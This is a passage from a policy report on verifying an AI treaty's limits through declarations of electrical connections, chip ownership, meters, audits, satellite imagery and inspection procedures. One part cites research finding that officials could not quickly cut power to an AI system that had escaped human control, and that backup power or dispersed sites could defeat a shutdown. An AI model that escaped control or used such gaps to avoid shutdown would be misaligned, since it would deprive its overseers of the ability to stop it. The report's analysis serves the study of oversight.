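AI chips are easier to count than generators because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. This supply chain is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips.

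Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The remainder limits what anyone could hide, because a secret data center also needs chips. If the total is right and every identified owner accounts for its chips, undeclared sites can have at most 4.5 million between them. At the H100's rate, those chips would draw about 5,800 MW. Many of them are probably in ordinary use at smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

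That is still far too many to be reassuring, because a site with 100,000 H100s would need only about 2% of the remainder and could reach the highest proposed training limit, 10^27 FLOP, in under ten months.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The sites Epoch AI had identified housed only about 3 million chips. A government that wanted to hide chips belonging to a known company could draw on up to 17 million others. The smaller figure would not mean much until owners showed inspectors their chips.

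Power declarations could help narrow the range. Suppose a country's companies own chips that need 2,000 MW, but its declared AI sites can supply only 1,500 MW. At least a quarter of the chips must then be switched off, abroad, or at sites the country has not declared as AI data centers. Spare capacity at declared sites is less informative, since those sites may just be waiting for chips.

### Equipment that never crosses a border

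Trade data is least complete for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China has large transformer manufacturers, including TBEA and China XD, and Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce. A transformer made in one province and installed in another does not appear in trade data. The United States has the same gap. Vantage's eight turbines in Virginia came from Solar Turbines, a Californian manufacturer, so import records would not have revealed the site.

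Smuggling can make trade data misleading even for imported equipment. If smugglers disguise where servers are going, as alleged in the Singapore case, two countries' customs records can agree on a false destination. Wasil and colleagues identify older chips as another weakness, because a state may have imported them before anyone kept careful records.

Customs data can also be late or incomplete. Many governments publish monthly figures within about two months, but some take more than a year, and others withhold categories they consider sensitive. A treaty body would do better to receive reports directly.

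To cover equipment made at home as well as imports, the parties could require reports of deliveries as well as exports. No published treaty draft found so far requires this for electrical equipment. Added to the illustrative clause, it might read:

> 8. Every month, each Party shall report each transformer above 10 MVA, gas turbine above 5 MW and other generator above 1 MW that its manufacturers deliver, at home or abroad, giving the maker, serial number, rating and intended place of use. A Party that receives such equipment shall confirm its location within 30 days if the treaty body asks.

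Monthly reports would provide data sooner than the Protocol's quarterly ones, and limiting confirmation to specific requests would spare the treaty body from resolving thousands of clerical mismatches. The paragraph would work best for imported equipment, because the exporting government usually has little reason to help the importer hide a site. If a Chinese data center used a Chinese transformer, the same government would supervise the manufacturer, the utility and the owner, and no other country would have a record of the sale.

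## Binding states without an independent grid regulator

If one government controls the utilities, the equipment makers and the data centers, it could falsify every record of a site in the same way. The lack of an independent regulator is only part of this problem. In some countries a regulator exists but takes orders from a ministry. In others the state owns the utility, so nobody outside the government has a copy of the records. States like these need outside checks. Other governments need engineers and money, because nobody has kept track of their large electricity users and they could not list them even if they wanted to.

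### How common independent regulators are

About 70% of developing countries have set up an electricity regulator since the 1990s, according to the World Bank's *How solid are regulatory frameworks for the power sector in developing countries?* The bank scored the laws of 82 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, as they stood in 2021. The average score for formal independence from government was 35%. Only 31% of the regulators paid wages competitive with those at the utilities they oversaw, which makes it hard to keep engineers who can read a utility's data.

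*Mapping ERRA Members Landscape* (Lo Schiavo and Odisharia, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of 37 members of an international association of energy regulators. Its index gives 40% of the weight to the appointment and job security of the regulator's leaders, 30% to decision-making and relations with government, and 30% to funding and staff. It placed 21 regulators in the top group, which has full decision-making powers and strong legal protection. Another 14 had independent powers in their main areas but weaker protection. Azerbaijan's regulator had only partial powers, and Dubai's mainly advised the government.

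The average score was 0.312 in the Middle East and Gulf, 0.360 in Africa, 0.371 in Central Asia and 0.510 in the European Union. But the groups do not follow the usual political divisions. Poland and Estonia are in the same group as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, while Pakistan and Mozambique are in the top group with France. If a treaty relaxed its checks for states with independent regulators, Poland would face stricter checks than Pakistan. The survey did not include China or the United States.

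Both studies assess written law, mostly as it applies to overseeing prices and service. A regulator that is free to set electricity prices may still have no right to know what a military base does with a 50 MW connection. Practice can also fall short of the law. BusinessGhana's *Senegal, Kenya Top African Development Bank's Electricity Regulatory Index* reports that after the African Development Bank (2025) assessed 43 African countries, the bank's energy policy director praised their progress but said that problems with independence, financing and enforcement persisted.

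Ownership of the power system matters as much as the regulator's status, because it determines how many separate organizations hold records. The World Bank's *Electric data* sorts 230 economies by how their power markets worked in 2024. In 72 of them, a single utility did everything from running power stations to sending bills. In 89, private companies could generate electricity but sold it to one central buyer. The other 69 had competing companies.

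A government with a central buyer would need private generators' help to understate the country's total supply, because they know how much power they delivered. A government with a single state utility would not need this help, but many countries that kept a single utility have brought in some private managers or owners (Akcura, Adewole and Mutambatsere, *Repurposing Power Markets*, 2024), who could notice a false entry.

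*Beyond the Textbook* (Fraser, 2024) argues that regulation needs to be stronger and broader where the state still owns the power stations and networks. The paper is concerned with prices and fair market access, but the risk of false declarations is another reason for the same advice. Grid institutions can lack independence in democracies too. According to a policy brief from T20 Brasil, a forum of research institutes that advises the G20, the company that runs South Korea's power market and grid reserves its board seats for the dominant utility, KEPCO, and KEPCO's subsidiaries.

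Missing records are a problem mainly in poorer countries. Only 48% of the 82 countries in the World Bank's study had a national grid code, the technical rules for connecting to the network and using it. Lo Schiavo and Odisharia found two regulators in countries where large gaps in metering kept utilities from billing households for what they used. A treaty body could pay for meters in these countries and give their governments longer to report. The risk of waiting is fairly small, because a large data center would stand out. On a grid with average demand of 500 MW, a 100 MW site would use a fifth of the electricity.

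### What the Chinese government already knows

China has plenty of records but no independent regulator to vouch for them. It had a separate State Electricity Regulatory Commission for about ten years, until the government merged it in 2013 into the National Energy Administration, which is part of the central planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The merger had a limited effect because the NDRC had kept control of electricity prices and the approval of large projects while the regulatory commission existed.

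Two companies owned by China's central government run most of the country's grid. State Grid serves over a billion people, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces. A list compiled from these two companies alone would miss western Inner Mongolia, where a third company, owned by the regional government, runs the grid. That area includes Huawei's AI data center at Horinger and VNET's in Ulanqab. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes both as among the largest in the country.

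Chinese planners also collect much of the information that a declaration would need before construction starts. Under NDRC rules issued in 2023, a developer must get an energy review for any project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of 0.57 MW, so the rule covers sites below the 1 MW lower tier of the illustrative clause. The developer's report describes the project, its equipment and its expected energy use. The rules exempt projects that involve state secrets from a separate review, so the files would be least complete for the sites of greatest concern to other countries.

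*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports 633 "large" and "hyperscale" data centers in China in 2023. The usual Chinese definition of a large data center starts at 3,000 racks of 2.5 kW each, or 7.5 MW, close to the proposed threshold of 10 MW. China could therefore probably produce most of its initial list within the treaty's deadline. Other governments would have trouble checking the list, because the count does not include addresses, owners or loads.

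Outsiders can find out a lot for themselves, as Cottier and Bye did by studying satellite images of the Horinger campus. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling towers and chillers, estimated how much heat this equipment could remove, and worked out how much computing equipment it could serve. The northern zone had too little cooling for AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough for 286 MW of computing equipment.

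The images also showed which buildings were running. One showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored smears that indicated the fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site was using 170 MW in August 2026 and would reach 216 MW in December, when the last of the four buildings was due to open. These figures are lower than 286 MW partly because the estimates assume that about 24% of the rack space is empty.

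Epoch AI dated the last building using a September notice in which the local government announced that the building's official filing was complete. Local officials therefore had a dated record of the project, and in this case they chose to publish part of it.

The estimate of computing capacity is much less certain than the estimate of power. Cottier and Bye put capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI expects only 80% of power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 286 MW means between about 204 and 400 MW. If the true figure were 286 MW and China declared 204 MW, the satellite images might not contradict the declaration. The undeclared 82 MW could run more than 50,000 H100s.

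China could not leave Horinger off the list, though, since other governments already know where it is and roughly how big. China's control over records would matter more for a site of 5 or 10 MW, which satellites can miss.

### Divided authority in the United States

Unlike China, the United States has independent regulators, but nobody there has a complete list of large connections either. At the federal level, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. State commissions regulate retail sales and local networks. Many utilities owned by cities or by their customers answer mainly to their own boards. Most of Texas is outside FERC's usual authority because its grid has few links to other states.

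The records of a single company can be spread across all these bodies. xAI's first data center in Memphis gets its power from Memphis Light, Gas and Water, a city-owned utility that buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation. The turbines for xAI's second site are in Mississippi, where state environmental officials oversee them. A treaty declaration would have to combine the files of city, state and federal bodies that have never had to produce a joint list.

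Congress could not order the state commissions to compile a list of large electrical connections, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not force state officials to run a federal program. Congress could instead require the utilities and data center owners to report directly to a federal office, or pay the states to help. Either option would require a new law and would probably lead to lawsuits.

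Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in the United States. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, they concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly to an AI system that had escaped human control. If the company did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even if they obtained an order, cutting the grid connection might not shut the system down, because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

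A declaration is less urgent than an emergency shutdown, so slow legal procedures are less of an obstacle. But the findings of Colgan and colleagues still matter for enforcement. Fines would be a more practical way to make owners report than threatening to disconnect them. In the United States, disconnection would be slow, and a site with its own generators could keep running for some time.

Colgan and colleagues also note that a shutdown could fail because an AI system can be hard to locate physically. A list of large connections would help, but many AI systems could run at sites below any workable threshold. Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous.

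Independent regulators would not stop a determined American government from hiding a site. A federal agency could build a data center on a military base and classify the records. The utility's staff would still know how much power the base received, but the law could forbid them to tell an inspector. Compared with China, the United States has more people outside the government who might notice or object, including local reporters, shareholders and judges. That makes a false declaration riskier, but it would not prove to other states that the list was complete.

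### How the IAEA uses a state's own accounts

The IAEA has worked with government-controlled records since the early 1970s. Under its model safeguards agreement, each state without nuclear weapons must set up its own system to account for nuclear material. A national office records how much material each plant receives, ships and holds, and reports the figures to the IAEA.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should end with 1,050 kg. If a count finds only 1,048 kg, the missing 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", which may be due to measurement error or theft. The energy balance for a substation works the same way.

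The IAEA checks the state's figures itself. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and send samples to the agency's own laboratory. They also seal containers and install cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agreement requires the agency to base its conclusions partly on these independent measurements.

How often inspectors visit depends partly on how well the state's system works. Under the model agreement, the agency is to consider whether reports arrive promptly, whether they match the inspectors' own measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. It is also to consider whether the national office is independent of the companies that run the plants. The agreement has no such criterion for independence from the government, because the drafters assumed that a government might cheat and relied on measurement to detect it.

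Under an AI treaty, a state could likewise receive fewer inspections if its utility and site owners gave matching reports and its figures agreed with the treaty body's own readings. This would give the government a reason to keep good records, since each unexplained error would bring more visits. The IAEA similarly tells states that the more accurate and complete their information under the Additional Protocol is, the fewer questions they should face.

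Under this approach, a well-organized government could still keep excellent accounts of everything it declared and hide the rest. Before 1991, Iraq's accounts of its declared nuclear fuel gave the IAEA little cause for alarm, while its enrichment program went on elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore visit declared sites less often in states that keep good accounts, without reducing the search for undeclared sites.

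Electricity is also harder to check afterwards than uranium, because an inspector can reweigh a container of uranium a year later but can't remeasure last month's electricity. If the utility's meter was wrong or someone changed its readings, the only reliable way to correct them is to use readings from another meter that was running at the time.

In a variation on the IAEA's system, Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear plants. The United States and China could use the same arrangement for large substations. The inspectors would have a strong reason to look carefully, although each country would also worry about spying.

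### What could replace a regulator's word

Six tools could make up for an independent regulator, at least in part. The table gives a judgment of each one used alone.

| Tool | Cost to the state | What it catches | Could a determined government defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally liable national authority | A new law and an office to enforce it | Companies that hide sites from their own government | Yes, easily |
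| Separate reports from utility and site owner | One more form for each site | Mistakes, and lies by one side | Yes, if it controls both |
| Meters owned by the treaty body | Foreign equipment at its substations | False utility readings and unmetered loads | Yes, by avoiding or removing the meters, but others may notice |
| Random audits | Inspectors at mostly innocent sites | Sites with a false stated use | Sometimes, especially with long notice |
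| Satellite estimates | No consent or work | Large sites missing from the list or badly understated | Yes, for small sites |
| Chip access conditional on compliance | Loss of imports if it breaks the rules | Nothing directly | Yes, if it makes or smuggles enough chips |

#### A liable authority and separate reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make violations a crime under its own law. An electricity rule could likewise oblige each state to punish companies for false reports and to name an official who signs the national declaration. This would work against a private owner who wanted to avoid inspections, but would do little about a secret government project, because prosecutors would be unlikely to charge an official for following orders. Still, the signature would make a false declaration harder to pass off as a clerical error, and an official who refused to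 sign might alert other states.

The national authority could also collect one report from the utility and another from the site's owner, and send both to the treaty body without correcting them. If the utility listed 40 MW for a warehouse and the owner listed 15 MW, someone would have to explain the difference. This would take an ordinary company a few hours. As with connection contracts, the method fails if the government controls both parties, because a state laboratory and a state utility could report the same false number.

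Reports from outside the country could provide a third version. VNET, for example, listed its shares on the American Nasdaq exchange in 2011 and has told investors how many megawatts of data centers it operates. A state could order such a company to give the treaty body a lower figure, but the company would then have to mislead its shareholders too.

#### Meters at large substations

A meter owned by the treaty body would let inspectors calculate an area's energy balance without relying on the utility's figure for supply.

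The number of meters would be large but manageable. With one for each 300 MW area, as in the earlier example, the United States would need about 1,500 and China about 4,000. If each meter cost $200,000 including installation, 5,500 would cost $1.1 billion, about a sixth of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Horinger site as it stood in August 2026. The treaty body could begin with a few hundred substations in regions that attract data centers.

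Inspectors would have to test and seal the instrument transformers as well as the treaty body's meter, because meters do not connect directly to high-voltage lines. Instrument transformers first reduce the current by a fixed ratio, such as 2,000 amperes to 5. If the utility secretly replaced one with a model that reduced 2,500 amperes to 5, the meter would still assume the old ratio and read 20% too low, showing a 300 MW flow as 240 MW. The hidden 60 MW could run about 46,000 H100s.

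A government could also supply a hidden site through a new line that bypassed the metered substation, or with generators at the site. Satellite images might show an overhead line, but probably not an underground cable like the one at Tarmiya. Metering, like any energy balance, would also fail to reveal a data center that paid for its power under a false description.

The simplest way to defeat the meters would be to remove them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment after the agency's board criticized it. The IAEA could not fully recover the information it lost, but it knew about the loss at once. An AI treaty could make removing a meter a violation in itself, so the treaty body would not have to prove what the state was hiding.

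#### Random audits

Audits would help find data centers with a false stated use. China uses roughly a third of the world's electricity, so on the earlier estimate of 30,000 steady loads above 1 MW it might have 10,000. Suppose 20 of these were secret AI clusters that the government had listed as warehouses and factories. The chance that a random sample would include at least one is:

> chance of detection = 1 − (1 − sites visited ÷ sites on the list)^number of false entries

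With 200 visits a year, the chance would be 33%, rising to 70% after three years if the clusters did not move. Inspectors would have to visit about 1,100 sites to have a 90% chance within one year. If there were only one false entry, 200 visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. Purely random audits are therefore much better at catching a government that splits its computing among many sites than one that hides a single cluster.

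The treaty body could improve these odds by visiting warehouses more often than steelworks, since AI servers would be easier to pass off as cold storage than as a furnace. It should still choose some sites at random, or the government would learn which descriptions rarely led to a visit.

Inspectors who choose sites from the utility's list will never visit one that is missing from it. They could instead choose substations at random and trace every large cable from each one to the customer it supplies. If 20 unlisted clusters were each connected to a different one of China's 4,000 substations, inspectors who checked 100 substations a year would have a 40% chance each year of reaching at least one of the clusters. The work would take longer than an ordinary site visit, and the state would have to let foreign engineers walk along its power lines.

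No published treaty draft found so far provides for electricity meters or audits of this kind. Added to the illustrative clause, the provision might read:

> 9. Each Party shall give its national authority the power to obtain records from every utility, site owner and government body. The Party shall forward reports from utilities and site owners separately and unaltered. The treaty body may install and seal its own meters at any substation that carries more than 50 MW. It may also inspect a random sample of substations and of customers above 1 MW each year, and shall inspect more where a Party's records have proved unreliable.

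#### Estimates from satellite images

Satellite imaging does not require the state's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested its value at two known sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

The Emirati site, in Ajman, belongs to the developer Khazna, which announced a 100 MW data center there in October 2024. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase.

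Images could check a ramp schedule in the same way, even if the government controlled the developer. But Khazna had published the location and was exaggerating its progress. A government with a secret site would hide both, so Ajman provides little evidence about whether images could find one.

Photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first data center in Memphis, although the company had been seeking permission for only 15. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outside evidence changed the company's behavior partly because residents were free to commission a flight and complain about what the photographs showed.

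The Memphis study also compared ways of estimating the site's power. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW. The utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW, and a third looked about the same size as the larger one. Adding the three gave roughly 300 MW, which matched what the utility later announced. This better estimate required the utility's published figures as well as the images. In a country where the government owned the utility and kept its figures secret, analysts would have only the wider range.

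Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Substations can also be hard to recognize because they are often inside buildings in China, and some are indoors in hot, dry countries such as the Emirates to control the temperature.

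Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about finding large sites, and argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the huge chillers they need are hard to hide. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that even a very large data center may look too generic to identify without a known location. Searching a whole country is also expensive, since commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer and a single set covering all of China would cost at least $144 million. Free images, at ten meters per pixel, are too coarse to show the fans on a chiller. Satellite images would be most useful to a treaty body for checking places that declarations, meters or informants had already pointed to.

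#### Making chip sales depend on compliance

Meters and audits need the state's permission, so a treaty has to give governments a reason to grant it. The parties could agree to sell AI chips only to states that submitted full declarations and admitted inspectors. A state that removed a meter would lose its next shipments.

Making chip sales conditional on electricity declarations would give the Emirates a strong incentive to declare, because they depend on imported chips. The US Commerce Department could have set this condition when it decided in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the country. An honest state would have to do some paperwork and give up some privacy, which is a small burden compared with the value of the chips.

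The incentive would be weaker for China. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger runs entirely on Huawei chips, about 105,000 of one model and 8,000 of an older one, so a ban on foreign chips would not shut it down. China would still give up something by refusing, because the main Huawei chip at the site has about three quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer models have about two and a half times as much. But a government building a secret project could use domestic chips for it and keep importing better ones for its declared sites until someone caught it.

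The United States would be even harder to pressure, since American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands have some influence through their place in the chip supply chain, but they would have to be willing to stop supplying their most important ally over an undeclared electrical connection. If one of the two biggest AI powers broke the treaty, a more credible penalty would be for the other to stop observing the treaty's limits too.

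## Resolving discrepancies and protecting what is declared

Suppose a state has declared a 60 MW connection as a steel foundry that melts scrap in electric furnaces. These furnaces work in batches, so the load should rise and fall through the day. But the utility's readings show a steady 57 MW, including nights and weekends. Exporters report sending 40 large chillers to the address over two years, but no furnaces. Allowing for cooling and other overheads, 57 MW could run about 30,000 H100s, which could reach the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP training limit in a day.

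The mismatch could still be innocent. The owner may have changed the process or rented the hall to a bitcoin miner, or a clerk may have picked the wrong category. The treaty body needs a procedure that resolves honest mistakes with little effort but still catches a cheating state before the evidence disappears. No published treaty draft found so far includes such a procedure for electrical connections, so the steps here are adapted from nuclear, chemical and AI texts.

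### Asking for an explanation

Under the Additional Protocol (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the IAEA must normally ask for clarification before it requests access, and it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. The Protocol sets no deadline for the response, but the MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It requires a state to acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

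Five days is short for a government that has to question a private company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the American rules for the Additional Protocol, normally gives a company 15 days. The treaty body could save time by asking for records a real foundry would already have, such as sales and scrap purchases. A steady 57 MW comes to about 500,000 MWh a year. Melting steel takes roughly half a megawatt-hour per tonne, so the foundry should produce about a million tonnes a year. About 110 trucks of scrap would have to arrive every day, which satellite images should show.

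Suppose the state replies on the fifth day that its entry is out of date and the works now refines zinc by electrolysis. This process runs day and night, so it would explain the flat load. At about 4 MWh per tonne, the plant would make 125,000 tonnes of zinc a year. In consultations with the state, the treaty body would ask who supplies the ore and who buys the metal. If the answers matched other countries' trade records, the state would correct its entry and nobody would need to visit. In this example, however, the state gives production figures but withholds the customers' names as commercial secrets.

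Each day of discussion also gives a cheating state time to clear the building. The 30,000 chips would fill 3,750 servers, and a crew working around the clock and removing one server every two minutes would finish in just over five days. The Protocol lets the IAEA skip the request for clarification if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and an AI treaty would need the same exception. The treaty body should start watching the site and its meter on the day it sends the question. A fall in load from 57 MW to 10 MW that week would be better evidence than the state's reply.

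### Getting inspectors inside

The three treaty texts have very different rules for what happens next.

| | Additional Protocol | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | IAEA staff | A state, or the agency's analysts | Any member state |
| Vote | None for ordinary access | A majority of the council must approve | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object |
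| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours in some cases | Access within 24 hours of the call | Short notice |
| Yearly limit | No number | 20 challenge inspections in each country | No limit on requests |

The MIRI draft's council has 15 members, so eight would have to vote for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which the OPCW describes as leaving no right of refusal, 12 members of a council that size would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. The difference matters when the suspected state has powerful friends, because a member that wants to avoid offending anyone can abstain, which helps to block an inspection under the MIRI rule but helps it go ahead under the convention's.

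Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have asked for improvised missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. A government that demands a challenge inspection makes a public accusation, may expose its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. These drawbacks probably explain much of the reluctance.

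An AI treaty should therefore let the treaty body's staff handle ordinary cases such as the foundry, as IAEA staff can, and require a council vote only when a state refuses. If a state turns the IAEA away, the agency's director general can call for a special inspection, which may need approval from the agency's board, according to Kerr and Nikitin.

Meeting a 24-hour deadline also depends on governments completing paperwork in advance. By the end of May 2025, 49 of the OPCW's 193 members had not arranged the required two-year visas for inspectors. Fifty-one had not said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not supplied radio frequencies for the team. In the MIRI draft, both the accusing and the accused state must approve the inspectors, so the agency would have to keep lists of people acceptable to each country.

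During the 24 hours, the MIRI draft allows officials to watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A guard at the gate would be worthwhile, because at one server every two minutes the crew could remove 720 in that time, nearly a fifth of the total. If the foundry were in the United States, its owner could cause some of the delay, because BIS gives an owner four hours to consent to an IAEA visit and has to seek a warrant if the owner doesn't.

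The Protocol's two-hour notice covers other buildings on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting, so it would not apply to the foundry. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) traces this rule to the experience at Tuwaitha in Iraq. An AI treaty could use the same rule for an unexplained building beside a declared data center.

The Protocol's rules for places a state has not declared would be a poor model. At first, inspectors may only take environmental samples, and they may look around only if the samples do not settle the question. Servers leave no particles to collect, so AI inspectors would need the right to look inside from the start.

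### What the state may cover up

Under the Protocol, a state can ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build weapons. Hirsch's examples are covering equipment and switching off computers. The restrictions must still let the IAEA get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on.

American officials who accompany the inspectors may remove papers and cover displays, and no photograph or document leaves the site without their consent. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* also excludes financial, sales, pricing, personnel and research data unless the Protocol requires them. If an AI treaty allowed the same exclusions, a state might refuse to show the foundry's electricity bills or a tenant's lease, so the treaty should name those records among the ones it requires.

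Inspectors can learn a lot from electrical equipment without seeing the secrets of a process. They could start by measuring the power in each cable at the foundry's substation. Suppose three cables carry 5, 7 and 45 MW. The state could screen off its zinc cells, but it would have to show where the 45 MW goes. Electrolysis needs large rectifiers and thick metal bars that carry thousands of amperes of direct current. A server hall usually has hundreds of smaller power supplies and a lot of network cable, so an engineer could tell the two apart.

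### Reaching a finding and referring it

If the inspectors find zinc cells, the state corrects its entry. If they find bitcoin machines, the state has failed to report a change of use but has not hidden an AI site. If they find AI servers, the declaration was false, which raises the question of what the servers had been used to train.

A state might also refuse to let inspectors in. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency's board can act without proof of a bomb if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. An AI treaty needs a similar rule, because otherwise a state that refused entry would do better than one that let inspectors in and was caught. The IAEA's board must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state can take most other disputes to arbitration, but not this finding.

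The IAEA's reporting deadlines would be too long for this case. The IAEA has 60 days to tell a state what it did during a visit, and 30 days to report results once it has reached them. In 60 days, 30,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. The MIRI draft includes a useful interim measure. If the treaty's agency cannot verify what AI hardware is doing, the state must switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off.

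The IAEA's board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The MIRI draft gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats on its own council but no veto. That council could decide by majority vote to order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. States are supposed to try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency.

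In the worst case, then, a wrong entry in an electricity register could help to justify bombing a factory. Conflicting records are a good reason to ask a question or make a visit, but they are far too weak a reason for force. Added to the illustrative clause, the procedure might read:

> 10. If records conflict, the treaty body may ask a Party for an explanation, and the Party shall give one within five days. From the time of the request, the Party shall keep the site's meters running and leave all computing equipment in place. If the explanation is inadequate, or if waiting could let evidence disappear, the Party shall admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Party may cover sensitive equipment but shall show what uses the power from any cable carrying more than 1 MW. Conflicting records alone do not prove a violation.

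### How many false entries inspectors would find

The foundry came to the treaty body's attention because its records conflicted. Without such a lead, inspectors would have to choose sites at random. Suppose a state has declared 1,000 connections as having no AI use, and five of those entries are false. If inspectors visit 20 sites, the chance that they miss all five is:

> (980 ÷ 1,000) × (979 ÷ 999) × (978 ÷ 998) × (977 ÷ 997) × (976 ÷ 996) = 90%

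They would therefore have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. The table shows how the chance changes if analysts first use utility and trade records to shorten the list, or if a lower threshold lengthens it.

| Sites on the list | False entries among them | Chance that 20 visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% |
| 100, after cross-checks | 5 | 68% |
| 100, after cross-checks that miss two false entries | 3 | 49% |
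| 10,000, with a lower threshold | 5 | 1% |
| 10,000, with a lower threshold | 50 | 10% |

Cross-checks help find false entries far more than extra inspectors could. For a 90% chance of finding a false entry, inspectors would have to visit 369 of the 1,000 sites without cross-checks, but only 37 of the 100 that the cross-checks don't clear. Even if the cross-checks wrongly clear two of the five false entries, inspectors still do much better than by choosing at random from all 1,000 sites.

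The treaty body should still make some visits at random, as in the audits described earlier. If it reserved five of its 20 visits for the other 900 sites, the chance of finding a false entry on the short list would fall from 68% to 56%, but every site would have some chance of being visited.

If a lower threshold only adds innocent sites, the chance of detection falls from 10% to 1%. The chance does not fall if the lower threshold also forces the state to spread its hidden computing over ten times as many false entries. In either case, the treaty body would need to compare the records automatically, because no realistic number of inspectors could make up for a list ten times as long. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 visits a year. If random audits counted toward that limit, they could leave no visits for a site like the foundry.

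#### How the chemical treaty chooses plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a random draw to select ordinary chemical plants for inspection. Sengupta (2018) quotes the draw's two main weighting factors: a fair geographical spread and the information the OPCW has about each plant. Under its first method, the OPCW picked a country, with every country equally likely, and then a plant within it. A plant in a country with hundreds of them was therefore unlikely to be inspected.

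*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) explains the method that replaced this approach. A formula scores each site by the number of plants on it, their production, the type of product, whether they make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and whether inspectors have been there before. Within each country, the OPCW sorts the sites it has never inspected into three groups by score.

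For 2015, it had 4,278 eligible sites and a budget for 169 inspections. It set aside a fifth of the inspections for return visits, then drew 85% of the rest from the highest-scoring groups, 10% from the middle and 5% from the lowest.

The draw favors important plants less than those percentages suggest. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that high-scoring sites made up 22% of the eligible total and received 40% of the inspections planned for 2022. One reason is that plants are grouped by country, so the top third in a country with only minor plants counts the same as the top third in a country with major ones.

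With the same weighting, 220 of the 1,000 connections in the example would receive eight of the 20 visits. If all five false entries were among those 220, the eight visits would have a 17% chance of finding at least one. That is better than 10% but well below the 68% that good cross-checks could give. Comparing records can reveal signs that a declaration is wrong, while the OPCW's formula ranks plants by what they could make.

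The Convention also limits how many of these inspections a country can receive each year. In the draw for 2022, some countries reached their limit, and the OPCW moved the extra inspections to other countries. In an AI treaty, such a rule could shift inspections away from the United States and China.

### What a list of large loads would reveal

Each full entry in the illustrative clause gives a site's coordinates, substation and generators, so a saboteur would learn where to cut the power and whether the site could keep running afterwards. The coordinates of a famous data center add little, since anyone can find it on a map. Entries for arms factories and military bases are more dangerous, and so is the list as a whole, which would show an enemy where a country's industry is most exposed.

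Companies would worry that a rival could use the ramp schedule to estimate how much computing they will have, and could learn who the end user is. At Hawesville, the 30-day deadline would have required an entry by 19 April 2026, months before TeraWulf announced its lease to Anthropic. If the two companies had already agreed to the lease by then, anyone who saw the entry could have traded on the news.

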